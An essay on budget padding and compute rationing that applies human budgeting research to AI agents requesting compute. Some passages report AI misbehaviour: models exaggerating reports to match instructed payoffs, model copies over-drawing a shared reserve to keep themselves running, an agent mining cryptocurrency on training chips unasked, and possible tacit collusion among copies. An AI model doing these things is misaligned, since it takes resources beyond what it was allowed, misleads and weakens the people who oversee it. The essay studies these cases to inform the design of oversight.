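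Managers can also infer from a new control that their colleagues lie. In *Think Twice before Going for Incentives*, Cardinaels and Yin (2013) first had everyone report costs under a fixed salary. The players acting as headquarters saw some of these reports, then chose whether to give new managers the same fixed salary or an incentive contract that made padding less profitable. Most chose the incentive contract. It reduced padding, but less than it could have, because the managers concluded that other people had been lying and became more willing to lie themselves. This effect appeared only when headquarters had seen earlier reports before choosing. A company that raises its hurdle rate right after a padding scandal could send the same message, although the experiment tested pay rather than hurdle rates.

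### Checks on reports

An imperfect check on costs can make managers more honest even if it carries no penalty. Hannan, Rankin and Towry (2006), in *The Effect of Information Systems on Honesty in Managerial Reporting*, argue that managers weigh the money they could make by padding their budgets against the benefit of appearing honest. When an information system gives headquarters some information about the true cost, it is harder to pad and still appear honest. By this reasoning, more precise information may not always help. If headquarters learns only that a plant costs between $80 million and $90 million, a manager who could build it for $82 million can claim $90 million and still look honest. With exact information, the manager can look honest only by giving up all the padding, and some managers may prefer to keep the money.

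Abdel-Rahim and Stevens (2021), in *Can the Superior's Choice of an Information System Diminish its Behavioral Benefit*, find that an information system improves honesty less when the superior has chosen to install it. *Earnings benchmarks, information systems, and their impact on the degree of honesty* (2016) finds that a system can make reports less honest when they determine whether the firm makes a profit or a loss, but makes them more honest in other cases.

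Headquarters can also base pay on actual results. In *Motivating Truthful Upward Communication of Private Information for Resource Allocation*, Chow, Hwang and Liao (2000) tested several ways to encourage honest reports, including the Groves mechanism, under which a manager's pay depends on the actual profit of the manager's own division plus the profits that other divisions forecast. Suppose the bakery and the frozen-food division want the same grant, and frozen food forecasts a profit of $1.5 million from it. The bakery's manager then gains from winning the grant only if the bakery would actually earn more than $1.5 million.

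In theory, the Groves mechanism makes honesty the best policy for managers who do not collude. In *Groves Mechanism vs Profit Sharing for Corporate Budgeting*, Arnold, Ponick and Schenk-Mathes conclude from experiments by Chow and colleagues and others that people generally still misreport under the mechanism, and that collusion isn't the reason. But the mechanism has done better than most of the other pay schemes that researchers compared it with. People therefore report more honestly than theory predicts when they would earn more by lying, and less honestly when they would earn more by telling the truth.

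### Competition for scarce capital

In the auction for a single plant, adding divisions steadily reduced the slack. Brüggen and Luft (2011), in *Capital rationing, competition, and misrepresentation in budget forecasts*, instead found that misreporting among people was worst when competition for capital was medium, rather than low or high. In their experiment, one player allocated capital among three others, each of whom could propose one project.

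One possible reason is that a lie is most likely to change the outcome when competition is moderate. A manager has little need to lie when there is money for nearly everyone, and may see no point in lying when there is money for almost no one. A company that slightly tightens a generous budget could therefore get less honest forecasts. Brüggen and Luft suggest that audits after the event are likely to be most valuable when competition is moderate.

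### From students to division managers

The subjects in these experiments were mostly students playing for small sums. In Douthit and Stevens's experiments, subjects earned about $20 on average, plus a $10 show-up fee, for a 45-minute session. The small stakes may be the lesser problem, since people in simpler lying experiments stayed about as honest when researchers raised the payoffs greatly. A bigger difference from real budgeting is that a student who pads a budget has to misstate a cost the computer has just displayed, while a division manager can choose the high end of a range of estimates and hardly feel dishonest.

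Other features of real companies also seem to reduce honesty. Church, Hannan and Kuang (2012) found that managers reported less honestly when other employees shared the benefit of the slack, presumably because padding the budget then felt less selfish. In a division, colleagues nearly always share in a loose budget. In *The effects of measurement basis and slack benefits on honesty*, Church, Kuang and Liu (2019) found that managers were less honest when they stated budgets in money than in nonfinancial measures, and when the slack did not benefit them directly.

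In *Participative Budgeting, Psychological Contracts, and Honesty of Communication* (2013), Krishnan, Marinich and Shields found that people were most honest when they had full influence over the budget and least honest when their superiors consulted them but followed their advice only in part. Headquarters gives divisions this partial influence whenever it invites requests and then cuts them.

Changing partners every round keeps reputation out of the results, but division managers deal with the same headquarters for years. They may become more careful for fear of getting caught, but they may also learn from each other. Paz, Reichert and Woods (2014) and Schwering (2017) found that padding grew over repeated rounds when managers could see one another's reports, because dishonest reports influenced them more than honest ones. Managers in an established division are therefore probably less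 honest than the students were.

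## Whether AI units that request compute fit the models

An AI agent, like a person, can ask headquarters for resources. Companies now give work to these agents, which are programs built on a language model that plan a task, use software tools and continue until they finish or someone stops them. Agents use compute, or time on specialized chips, which companies often measure in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Here, an AI unit means an agent or a team of agents that requests and uses compute inside an organization.

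### How AI companies divide compute among people

Public accounts of how AI companies divide compute mostly concern human teams. Google has tried both pricing compute and allocating it directly. According to *Google's own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Star in May 2026, researchers at the former Google Brain lab received credits and bought chips at a price that varied with demand. Some pooled their credits or used the credits of teammates who were asleep or on vacation. Google merged Brain with its other AI lab, DeepMind, in 2023, and current and former employees say that compute now goes mostly to high-priority projects such as Gemini, the company's main AI model.

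Direct allocation affects what researchers propose. Andrew Dai, who left Google to found a startup, said that people who want more compute often choose short-term questions whose answers might improve the next Gemini. Researchers can also lose compute they have been granted. In 2024, Google paused some research projects for about a quarter to make room for a large training run, and some people abandoned their work. Google also offered researcher Anna Goldie more compute to persuade her to stay, so it apparently expects researchers to value a larger share, much as managers in the models value a larger division.

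Nvidia, whose chips run most AI models, turns down its own researchers. Goldman (2026) reports in *Even Nvidia's own research teams can't get enough GPUs* that Bryan Catanzaro's research teams want more chips, but the chief executive tells him that customers have already bought them. In *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, taekim quotes Brockman as saying that compute has been scarce for many years and that the most intense conversations inside OpenAI are about who gets it. OpenAI has also shut down video generation. Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, links the shutdown to Brockman's belief that text models are the right technology to bet on, which makes it a case of winner-picking.

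In most of these cases, companies ration compute because it is scarce, not to discourage padded requests. Google's cloud business has more than $460 billion of contracted work that it has not yet recorded as revenue, and Nvidia can sell any chip that its researchers don't get. If another 10,000 chips arrived tomorrow, these companies would presumably hand them out instead of keeping to a limit. Nobody in these accounts attributes a refusal to padded requests.

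### Whether an AI unit knows what it needs

In the padding models, the manager knows the project's true cost and headquarters knows only a range. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, tested whether agents have such knowledge. Before each of 500 real software repairs, eight language models could inspect the code and had to forecast how many tokens they would use. The correlation between forecast and actual use never exceeded 0.39. All the models tended to forecast too little, the opposite of padding, but they had no reason to pad because nothing depended on the forecast.

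Part of the difficulty is that a repair doesn't take a fixed amount of compute. When the same model did the same repair four times, the highest token count was on average about twice the lowest, and the gap could reach 30-fold. People could not predict token use well either. Some repairs that experts expected to take less than 15 minutes used more tokens than the average repair of over an hour.

Headquarters can often forecast an agent's use about as well as the agent can. Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *TokenCast*, trained a statistical forecaster on records of earlier runs. For software repairs by the model GPT-5.4, the forecaster's average error before the start was 144,000 tokens, compared with 152,000 for the agent's estimate. Once a run was under way, the error was 80,000 for the forecaster and 126,000 for the agent. The agents were also overconfident. The ranges they gave at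 the start of a task should have contained the final total 90 percent of the time but did so only 53 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for the forecaster.

The agent does have an advantage on unfamiliar work. When the forecaster's records lacked a type of task, its error for the rest of a run was 47 percent larger than the agent's. After 20 tasks of that type, the forecaster's error was 15 percent smaller than the agent's. This fits Williamson's suspicion that padding is worst where the work is least familiar, though here headquarters could catch up.

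This difference changes the best cutoff. Suppose an AI unit's job is worth $120 and needs from $80 to $120 of compute, like the plant on a smaller scale. The plant's cutoff would earn headquarters $10 on average. But if neither side knows the cost and headquarters pays for the compute used, it should fund every job, which earns it $20 on average. An AI unit doing routine work is closer to the second case.

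A spending cap that lets the unit decide how to spend below the limit also relies on the unit to divide the money sensibly. In *Explore or Confirm?* (2026), models had a fixed number of noisy measurements to split between trying new candidates and re-testing promising ones. Three of the five models re-tested so much that they found few good candidates. Gemini 3.1 Pro re-tested too little, even though it sometimes reasoned at great length before a round. In one setting, 78 percent of its final choices rested on a single measurement. Headquarters might do better to set part of the split itself.

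### Whether it gains from more compute than the task needs

An AI unit has no career to advance, so any gain it gets from extra compute would have to come from its instructions, its training, or some other goal that compute is useful for.

Instructions can create such a motive. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, showed eight models a number between 0 and 1 and had them send a message about it to a receiver. The receiver wanted to act on the true number, but the models' instructions gave them a higher payoff if the receiver acted on a slightly higher one. The study logged 39,569 messages. Under the basic instructions, the models typically overstated the number by exactly the amount they were instructed to prefer. When the instructions contained no such preference, they reported the true number. By this pattern, a unit that needs $100 and is instructed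 to prefer $8 more would ask for $108. Telling the models to be honest, or to maximize their payoff, made almost no difference.

Headquarters could easily undo this kind of padding by subtracting the $8. Theory predicts that a sender with this motive would give only a range. The models didn't do this unprompted, but after a hint about how many ranges to use, the reasoning models named a theoretically correct range in 20 to 99 percent of their messages. If a unit learned from experience which requests succeed, its padding might therefore become harder to undo.

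Training can have a similar effect without anyone intending it. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) capped the tokens of an agent that repairs small programs. On one set of programs, it solved 63 percent with enough tokens for about one attempt, 71 percent with enough for two, and 82 percent with enough for four. If training rewards solved tasks and doesn't penalize token use, an agent gains from each further attempt even when the attempt costs more than it is worth. A manager whose bonus is based on profit, with no charge for capital, has the same incentive to use too much.

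Compute is also useful for almost any goal, so a unit with aims beyond its task could want more of it. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues studied a related motive in *Draining the Energy Commons* (July 2026). Four copies of a model each managed an electricity user with a surplus by day and a shortage at night, and drew on a shared reserve that partly renewed itself. The copies were told to keep their own operations running and couldn't communicate. The researchers tested models from the GPT, Gemini and Grok families.

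The copies preserved the reserve as long as renewal could keep up with demand. When demand was 20 percent above the maximum renewal rate, their requests averaged 1.21 times that rate over the first 12 rounds. Within five to seven rounds, the reserve fell below the level at which it renewed fastest, which reduced the copies' own later supply. The researchers calculated that even selfish players would have preserved the reserve if they had been reasonably patient.

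Compute differs from this reserve because leaving a chip idle today does not produce more computing tomorrow. The experiment is more relevant to Malenko's spending account, which works only if the manager cares that spending now leaves less for later. An AI unit that behaved like these copies would probably use up such an account too early.

An AI unit may also overspend without gaining anything. Bai and colleagues found that models generally used more tokens on the repairs that all of them failed than on those that all of them solved, probably because they could not detect hopeless tasks. A quarter of the uncapped runs by Nabi and colleagues stopped at a hidden ceiling of 40,000 tokens, and these runs used most of the tokens. To headquarters this looks like empire building, and a spending cap limits it in the same way. A higher hurdle rate would do little, because the unit sincerely predicts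 success at a low cost.

### Whether it keeps what is left over

A unit that requests compute may have no slack to keep. Using records like those Bai and colleagues analyzed, which list the tokens an agent used in every round, headquarters can pay for actual use and leave the rest in the common pool. A unit that asks for $108 of compute and uses $100 gains nothing from the other $8. Its request still does some harm if headquarters reserves chips that another unit could have used.

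A meter shows how much compute a unit used but not whether the task required it. A unit could run needless checks or work on something else, much as a division can hire needless consultants. In several of the more expensive models, about half of all actions on files repeated an earlier action on the same file. Some of this repetition was surely useful, since programmers also reopen files to test changes, but the token count does not separate useful repetition from waste.

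Unused tokens matter more if an agent's budget carries over from one task to the next. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) describes commercial agents that already keep a memory, a mailbox and an account over long periods. If headquarters let such an agent save unused tokens for its own purposes, the agent would have slack in the same sense as a human manager.

### Whether headquarters can pay it for restraint

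In some of the models, headquarters can ration less if it pays managers to report honestly or to invest less. Su tested whether the promise of a reward affects language models. The language models attempted 60 tasks, such as finding a meeting time or planning a project, under each of four conditions, for 240 runs. In half the runs, the instructions said that the agent's bonus and continued employment depended on success. This had no detectable effect. With the standard compute allocation, agents succeeded in 87 percent of runs with the promise and 90 percent without it.

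In half the runs, Su also changed the allocation. The more valuable tasks went to a stronger model with more room to reason, and every failed task got a second try. Success on the hardest type of task rose from 60 to 100 percent, while the average cost rose to 4.8 times its previous level. A stronger model with a second try should do better whether or not it responds to incentives, though Su treats allocation as a real incentive and the promise as mere words. The promised bonus was also for success rather than for saving compute, so the experiment leaves open whether a reward could get a model to use less.

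Announcing a limit did not help either. In the main experiment of Nabi and colleagues, a cap of about two attempts lowered the share of solved tasks from 73.5 to 53.5 percent and the tokens used per solved task from 13,720 to 1,179. The agent solved 57.9 percent when the instructions mentioned the cap and 60.7 percent when they contained an irrelevant sentence of similar length instead. A running count of the remaining tokens made no difference. These results come from a fairly small model doing short repairs, and a stronger model might plan better around a budget.

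Headquarters may be able to change what AI units aim for, which it cannot do with people. If it trains its own models, it can subtract a penalty for tokens used from the reward for solving a task, as residual income subtracts a charge for capital from profit. The penalty has to be about right, because a model that learns to save too much will give up on tasks that deserve more compute. A company that rents its models from a developer may not be able to train them this way.

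### Whether headquarters can check its requests

Headquarters can often check an AI unit's request by rerunning the task from the same starting point, whereas it can't build the same plant twice to see what it should have cost. A rerun uses about as much compute as the original, but, as in Harris and Raviv's model, headquarters needs to check only some requests. Rerunning a third of them adds about a third to the compute bill. That may be acceptable for small repairs but hardly for a task that occupies thousands of chips for months.

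A single rerun also proves little when the same agent's compute use can double by chance. Suppose the compute used in a run typically differs from its average by a third. If a unit inflates its use by 20 percent, headquarters can't detect this from one task. But if headquarters reruns 100 tasks once each, the error in the comparison across all of them is only about 5 percent, and the padding becomes clear.

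Forecasts are a check that takes less computation. Ouyang and colleagues' forecaster needed about 33 milliseconds per software repair, even when it updated its forecast after every step. Headquarters could rarely revise a human division's budget that often. On recorded runs, stopping rules based on the forecasts used 21 percent fewer tokens than fixed caps and let the same share of runs finish, though this does not show how many of those runs solved the task.

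Committing to a cap may also be easier with AI units. In the experiments of Nabi and colleagues, software ended each run at the cap, and the agent had no superior to lobby. But the people who set a cap can still raise it, and they will be tempted to when an expensive run seems nearly finished.

### When AI units are copies of each other

If a copy of the same model does the rerun, it may waste tokens in the same way as the original. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how far models' errors on forecasting questions coincide. The correlation was 0.68 between copies of one model and 0.40 between different models. If *N* forecasters have errors with correlation ρ, together they are worth

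*N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1) × ρ)

independent forecasters. Ten copies are therefore worth about 1.4, and ten different models about 2.2.

Using a different model for the check helps only partly, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models tend to make similar mistakes. According to *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026), estimates of this similarity depend on which models and questions are included and on how much agreement would be expected by chance. For example, if some questions are hard for every model, even unrelated models will often fail on the same ones.

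Similarity can sometimes help headquarters. In the earlier auction for a single plant, the divisions' costs were independent. If ten copies compete for one job, they will probably all need about the same compute. If they bid honestly, the second-lowest bid will be close to what the winner actually needs, so headquarters will get nearly all the surplus. But the copies would all gain from bidding high together, and if they reason alike, they may do so without communicating.

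*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, April 2026) studied a similar temptation. Models bid for a resource, paid what they bid and received shares in proportion to their bids. When told to maximize profit in the current round only, they settled on the selfish equilibrium, in which each of two players bids 0.5 and earns a profit of 0.5. Other models played ten rounds with instructions that explained how everyone gains if all bids fall together. They cut their bids, in one case to 0.1. If both players bid 0.1, they keep the same shares and each earns 0.9, but the total they pay falls from 1 to 0.2.

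Headquarters could not rely on such a price to make units economize. However, the instructions nearly stated the strategy outright. In larger groups, the models did not reach this outcome when they saw only the total of all bids, which suggests that headquarters should keep individual bids secret.

Models that reason similarly can also request the same resource at the same time. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, February 2026), three or four models decided in each round whether to request one unit of a resource when only one or two units were available. A model gained a point if it requested a unit and there was enough for everyone who asked, or if it held back and there was a shortage. Otherwise it lost a point. Requests exceeded supply in 72.5 percent of rounds with larger models and 53.8 percent with smaller ones.

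Mori and Johnson compare these rates with a rule under which each agent makes a request at random, with a probability equal to capacity divided by the number of agents. Under that rule, requests exceed capacity in 26 percent of rounds with three agents and one unit, and in 31 percent with four agents and two units. This is a demanding standard because the rule serves the whole system rather than each agent's score. If agents randomized to maximize their own scores, requests would exceed capacity in 50 and 57 percent of rounds. The smaller models therefore exceeded capacity about as often as self-interest would predict, and only the larger ones did so clearly more often. The two groups of runs also differed in other ways, so size may not be the reason.

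Models look better in tests of honesty. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, June 2026) reports simulations of job markets, school admissions and nursery places in which models ranked the partners they wanted and a central procedure then matched them. The models reported their preferences truthfully much more often than people did in comparable experiments, both under a standard procedure that gives no reason to lie and under a variant in which lying can sometimes help. A third procedure, which also gives no reason to lie, did not always produce more honesty than that variant. Incentives alone therefore do not explain the models' honesty, so it is hard to predict how honest models would be under a new budget rule.

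*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a design that would suit budget requests. It measures exaggeration directly by recording what each model believes before the rules of the competition can affect its answer, then comparing that belief with what the model reports when six agents compete.

None of these experiments tests an AI division facing a hurdle rate. Some other experiments put the model in headquarters' place. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) has a model reallocate resources after hearing from advisers with private information. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), models manage a simulated company's resources for 132 months, and only 16 percent of runs survive to the end. Researchers could easily test how an AI division responds to a hurdle rate by repeating Douthit and Stevens's budgeting game with a language model in place of the student manager, varying both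 the hurdle and what the model gains from slack.

| Assumption | Human division | AI unit | Evidence on AI units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows its needs better than headquarters | Usually | Little advantage on routine work, more on unfamiliar work | Bai and colleagues; Ouyang and colleagues |
| Gains from more than the task needs | Often, through slack, size or promotion | Depends on instructions and training; may overspend without any gain | Hasani Balyani and colleagues; Nabi and colleagues |
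| Keeps what is left over | Yes, as slack | Not if headquarters pays only for metered use; possible with a budget that carries over | Usage records in Bai and colleagues; no direct test |
| Responds to pay | Yes, though pay schemes work less well than theory predicts | A promised bonus for success had no detectable effect; pay for restraint untested | Su |
| Headquarters cannot cheaply learn the true cost | Mostly true | Partly true: use is easy to meter, but reruns cost as much as the task and vary widely | Bai and colleagues; Ouyang and colleagues |
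| Divisions have independent information | Plausible for unrelated businesses | Doubtful for copies of one model | *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*; *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* questions such measurements |
| Exaggerates whenever it pays | Only in part; many people give up some slack | Varies with instructions and rules | Hasani Balyani and colleagues; Hoshino and colleagues |
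| Headquarters can keep to its rule | Through habit and reputation | Software can enforce a cap, but people can raise it | Nabi and colleagues |

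## What it would cost to ration compute below AI units' requests

No company has published what it loses by refusing compute to its agents, so the main example uses invented numbers. An AI unit proposes a task worth 130 chip-hours, meaning that headquarters would give up at most 130 hours on one AI chip to get it done. The task needs anywhere from 80 to 120 chip-hours, with every amount equally likely, and only the AI unit knows the exact amount. In this example, the unit also asks for as much as it can get and keeps whatever it doesn't use, although the evidence on whether real AI units do either is mixed.

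Under the cutoff formula for padded costs, headquarters should offer 105 chip-hours, halfway between the task's value and the lowest possible need. AI units that need more than 105 can't do the task, so headquarters in effect refuses 37.5 percent of tasks. If headquarters knew every need, it would gain an average of 30 chip-hours per task. With the cutoff, it gains 15.6, the AI units keep 7.8 as slack, and the other 6.6 are lost to refusals. If headquarters instead gives every unit 120, it avoids refusals but gains only 10, and the AI units keep 20.

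Rationing therefore prevents about 12.2 chip-hours of slack per task but loses 6.6 chip-hours' worth of work, equal to a tenth of the compute that headquarters hands out. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If a company handed out $50 billion of compute under this rule, its refusals would cost it $5 billion a year. A real company would lose much less, because much of its compute goes to serving customers and to training runs that no agent requested.

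If the AI units are honest, the loss from rationing brings no benefit. When headquarters funds reported needs up to a limit, a limit of 120 works better than 105 if more than about 46 percent of AI units are honest.

### Changes that end the rationing

The table changes one assumption at a time. All amounts are average chip-hours per task.

| Case | Best cutoff | Tasks refused | Headquarters' gain | Slack | Lost in refusals |
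|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 105 | 37.5% | 15.6 | 7.8 | 6.6 |
| Need is between 90 and 110 | 110 | 0% | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Task is worth 160 | 120 | 0% | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Headquarters recovers half of unused compute | 113.3 | 17% | 20.8 | 6.9 | 2.2 |
| Headquarters recovers all unused compute | 120 | 0% | 30 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, headquarters knows from metered records of similar tasks that the need is always between 90 and 110. It can then fund every task, as with the warehouse, whose cost was easier to predict than the plant's. This is the widest range centered on 100 for which a task worth 130 needs no rationing.

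The best cutoff also rises when tasks are more valuable, by half a chip-hour for each extra chip-hour of value. Once tasks are worth 160 chip-hours, headquarters does best to fund everything. If it kept the old cutoff of 105 for those tasks, it would earn 34.4 instead of 40.

Recovering unused compute removes the reason for rationing, because a generous grant then uses only the compute the task needs. Headquarters should fund every task once it can recover three-quarters of the unused compute. In the original example, full recovery is worth 14.4 chip-hours per task to headquarters, far more than the 5.6 that rationing adds over giving everyone 120. A company should therefore consider better metering before a stricter cutoff, unless its AI unit would rather use leftover compute on needless work than return it.

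### When spare compute does harm

The analysis so far assumes that headquarters loses only the chip-hour itself when it grants a spare one. An agent could do further damage by using spare compute for something harmful. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that an agent in training used chips meant for the training to mine cryptocurrency, although nobody had asked it to. The training needed those chips, so a smaller grant might not have stopped the agent. The case shows that harmful use can happen, but not how much harm to expect from an average spare chip-hour.

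Let *h* be that further harm, measured in chip-hours, *V* the task's value, *a* the lowest possible need and *t* the cutoff. A task that needs *c* leaves *t* − *c* to spare, so headquarters gains

*V* − *t* − *h* × (*t* − *c*)

Raising the cutoff slightly brings in tasks that have nothing to spare and earn *V* − *t* each. As in the padding model, it also raises the grant of every task that already had funding, but each extra chip-hour now costs headquarters 1 + *h*. Because all needs are equally likely, there are *t* − *a* already-funded tasks for each new one that an extra chip-hour brings in. Headquarters should stop raising the cutoff when the gain and the cost are equal:

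*V* − *t* = (1 + *h*) × (*t* − *a*)

*t* = (*V* + (1 + *h*)*a*)/(2 + *h*)

If *h* is zero, the formula reduces to the halfway rule. Recovering half of the unused compute is the same as setting *h* to −0.5, which gives the 113.3 in the table above. If the formula gives a cutoff above the highest possible need, headquarters should fund every unit.

| Harm per spare chip-hour | Best cutoff | Tasks refused | Headquarters' gain | Slack | Further harm | Lost in refusals | Headquarters' gain if everyone gets 120 |
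|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 105 | 37.5% | 15.6 | 7.8 | 0 | 6.6 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 50% | 12.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 96.7 | 58% | 10.4 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 12.6 | −10 |
| 3 | 90 | 75% | 6.25 | 1.25 | 3.75 | 18.75 | −50 |

When each spare chip-hour causes further harm equivalent to one chip-hour, headquarters refuses 58 percent of tasks and loses 12.6 of the 30 it could attain. It accepts that loss because giving everyone 120 chip-hours would leave it worse off than funding nothing.

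The objection that rationing shrinks the total to give the owners a larger share is also weaker if slack does harm. Someone who counts an AI unit's slack as a benefit has no reason to ration when the slack is harmless. But if *h* is 1, the harm cancels that benefit, and even this person would set a cutoff of 105.

When *h* is 1, narrowing the range of needs to between 90 and 110 no longer ends the rationing. The best cutoff is then 103.3, and headquarters refuses a third of tasks. If needs range from 80 to 120, a task would have to be worth 200 before headquarters funded every request. Full recovery still works, because it leaves an AI unit no spare compute to misuse, and it is now worth 19.6 chip-hours per task instead of 14.4.

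The formula assumes that every spare chip-hour does equal harm, but a few might be harmless even if a large block is dangerous. If the danger began only above 25 spare chip-hours, the original cutoff of 105 would already prevent it, since every task needs at least 80.

### Rare, very large payoffs

The example also assumes that every task is worth 130, but some computing projects are worth far more than anyone could have shown in advance. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, by proving that a fluid's speed can become infinite under a smooth outside force. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports that about 10,000 agents worked for about 88 hours, and that a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million.

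The software developer Simon Willison gets the same $15 million by applying the public price of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model to all 300 billion tokens that the agents wrote, including those on other problems. About 130 billion of them went to Navier–Stokes, which would cost $6.5 million at that price. OpenAI used a stronger internal model, so its actual cost may have been quite different.

OpenAI does not intend to claim the $1 million prize for solving the problem. A headquarters that compared the bill with the prize would have refused the project. The real benefits were knowledge and reputation, which are hard to enter in a budget request. These benefits may be smaller for the world than for OpenAI. The mathematician Terence Tao warned that efforts like this could discourage researchers from sharing promising ideas, because a company might finish the work first.

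In the example, suppose one task in 1,000 turns out to be worth an extra 30,000 chip-hours, and neither headquarters nor the AI unit can tell which. The average value rises from 130 to 160, so headquarters should fund every request. The case for a looser cap is stronger if the hardest problems are worth the most and need the most compute. If all the rare high-value tasks need more than 105, a cutoff of 105 excludes them all, and headquarters earns 15.6 per task when it could earn 40 by giving every task 120.

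Headquarters' own records may not reveal the mistake. If the payoffs are spread evenly and headquarters funds 625 of 1,000 requests, there is a 54 percent chance that it has never seen one of them. The regret-based cap addresses this problem by rising with the best conceivable return. Hu and colleagues quote the investor Charlie Munger, who wrote of Berkshire Hathaway that "almost all huge errors were in not making a purchase." But Munger was describing a company choosing its own investments, where nobody was padding a request.

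The argument depends heavily on how likely the large payoff is. If one task in 10,000 has it, the average value is only 133 and the best cutoff rises to just 106.5. Routine software repairs probably have no such payoff.

Rare disasters also affect the best cutoff. With a cutoff of 105, funded tasks have 12.5 chip-hours to spare on average. If one funded task in 1,000 misuses them and does 12,500 chip-hours of damage, the average harm is one chip-hour per spare chip-hour. Including both this harm and the rare payoff of 30,000 gives a best cutoff of 106.7, close to its original value. A company that loosens its cap to allow more discoveries should therefore be fairly sure that spare compute can't do much damage.

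### Starting small

Headquarters can give a long shot some of the compute it requests and decide on the rest after seeing early results. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says the company first tried all the open Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous questions in mathematics, along with some easier ones. Nearly 100 agents working for about 50 hours settled a related question about fluids without viscosity. OpenAI moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes only after that result, which took at most 5,000 agent-hours, under 1 percent of what 10,000 agents would use in 88 hours.

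An example shows how much this order can matter. Suppose a full attempt at a hard problem takes 120 chip-hours and has a 1 in 200 chance of producing a result worth 20,000 chip-hours. The average result is worth 100 chip-hours, so headquarters loses an average of 20 per attempt. Now suppose headquarters first runs a trial that takes one chip-hour, and continues only if the trial looks promising. The trial looks promising for every attempt that would succeed and for 5 percent of those that would fail. Headquarters then uses about 7.6 chip-hours per problem, for an average net gain of about 92. Even if the trial missed half of the successes, the net gain would be about 43.

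OpenAI's case is good evidence that early results can guide compute to the right place. It isn't evidence about padded requests, because OpenAI's researchers assigned the compute and the agents didn't have to ask for it. Mathematics also suits this approach unusually well, since a computer can check a proof and an agent can't exaggerate a proof that has passed the check. In other fields, an AI unit might make its early results look more promising than they are.

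### Scarce compute and withheld compute

A company may refuse requests because the chips would be more valuable on other work. Suppose a chip-hour would produce 1.2 chip-hours' worth of value on another project. A task that needs 115 chip-hours then displaces work worth 138, so headquarters should refuse it even if it knows the exact need. If headquarters knew every task's need, it would fund tasks that need up to 108.3 chip-hours and refuse the other 29 percent. The high internal price wastes nothing, because the chips produce more value elsewhere.

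If only the AI unit knows the need, the best cutoff falls to 94.2 and headquarters refuses 65 percent of tasks. Scarcity accounts for 29 percentage points of that, and headquarters adds the other 35 or so to limit slack. So the refusal rate alone doesn't show how much compute a company is deliberately withholding. As with capital, the refusals are a choice if chips sit idle or the company could rent more at the ordinary price.

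Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that supply was tight and that the hourly price of an AI chip had risen by about 30 percent that year. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden excess of supply by late November. But EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) shows the rental price of one Nvidia chip rising in the same week that another's fell.

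Headquarters has to adjust an internal price when such changes occur. If compute no longer has extra value elsewhere but headquarters still charges 1.2, it will continue to refuse tasks that need between 108.3 and 120 chip-hours. This loses 4.6 chip-hours per task even when needs are known.

Companies with long contracts can make a similar mistake. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports that some startups may have committed to more servers than they can use. Such a company has to pay for its servers anyway, so using an idle one costs it only the rent someone else would pay, plus some electricity. If headquarters charges its AI units the contract price, it will refuse work that is worth doing.

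### Funding refused requests at random

Headquarters could estimate the returns it forgoes by funding a random sample of the requests it refused and measuring what they return. Lenders have run similar experiments. In *Expanding Credit Access*, Karlan and Zinman (2010) studied a South African lender that made loans at an annual rate of 200 percent and approved a random selection of applicants it had initially rejected. The borrowers benefited, and there was some evidence that the lender made money on the loans too. *Expanding Microenterprise Credit Access* describes a lender in Manila that randomly accepted some marginally creditworthy applicants, and reports some evidence that their businesses earned higher profits.

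A company could have software pick one in ten of its refused requests at random, so that nobody can steer the grants to a favorite project, and give each one 120 chip-hours. The company should then record what each task was worth and how much compute it used, and rerun a few tasks to estimate how much compute they needed.

The lottery slightly weakens the cutoff, because an AI unit might turn down 105 chip-hours for a one-in-ten chance of 120. In the original example, the unit would gain from this only on tasks that need more than about 103.3 chip-hours, which adds 4 percent of all tasks to the refusals. The test lowers headquarters' gain from 15.6 to 15.0 chip-hours per task. The loss would be even smaller if the test ran on servers that would otherwise be idle, and a refused computing task, unlike a refused factory, can often wait for idle servers.

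About 2,400 requests would produce 1,000 refusals and 100 random grants. If the returns on individual tasks typically differ from their average by 40 chip-hours, a sample of 100 measures the average with a typical error of 4 chip-hours. The average refused task in the example is worth about 18 chip-hours more than it needs, a difference the test should detect clearly.

That result alone wouldn't show that the cutoff is too strict, because even the best cutoff refuses some tasks worth doing. The company also has to know how much slack the refusals prevent. It could find out by randomly assigning AI units a cutoff of 105 or 120, then comparing the compute they request and waste on similar tasks. If the looser rule adds 12.2 chip-hours of slack per task and the stricter one loses 6.6 in refused work, the stricter rule is worth keeping. If the looser rule adds no slack, the stricter one loses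 useful work for no benefit. This comparison is easier with AI units than with people, because copies without a shared memory can't tell each other which rule they face.

When compute is truly scarce, each random grant takes chips from another task. The company should then compare the returns on refused tasks with those on the least valuable funded tasks, since a refused task can be profitable and still return less than any task that was funded.

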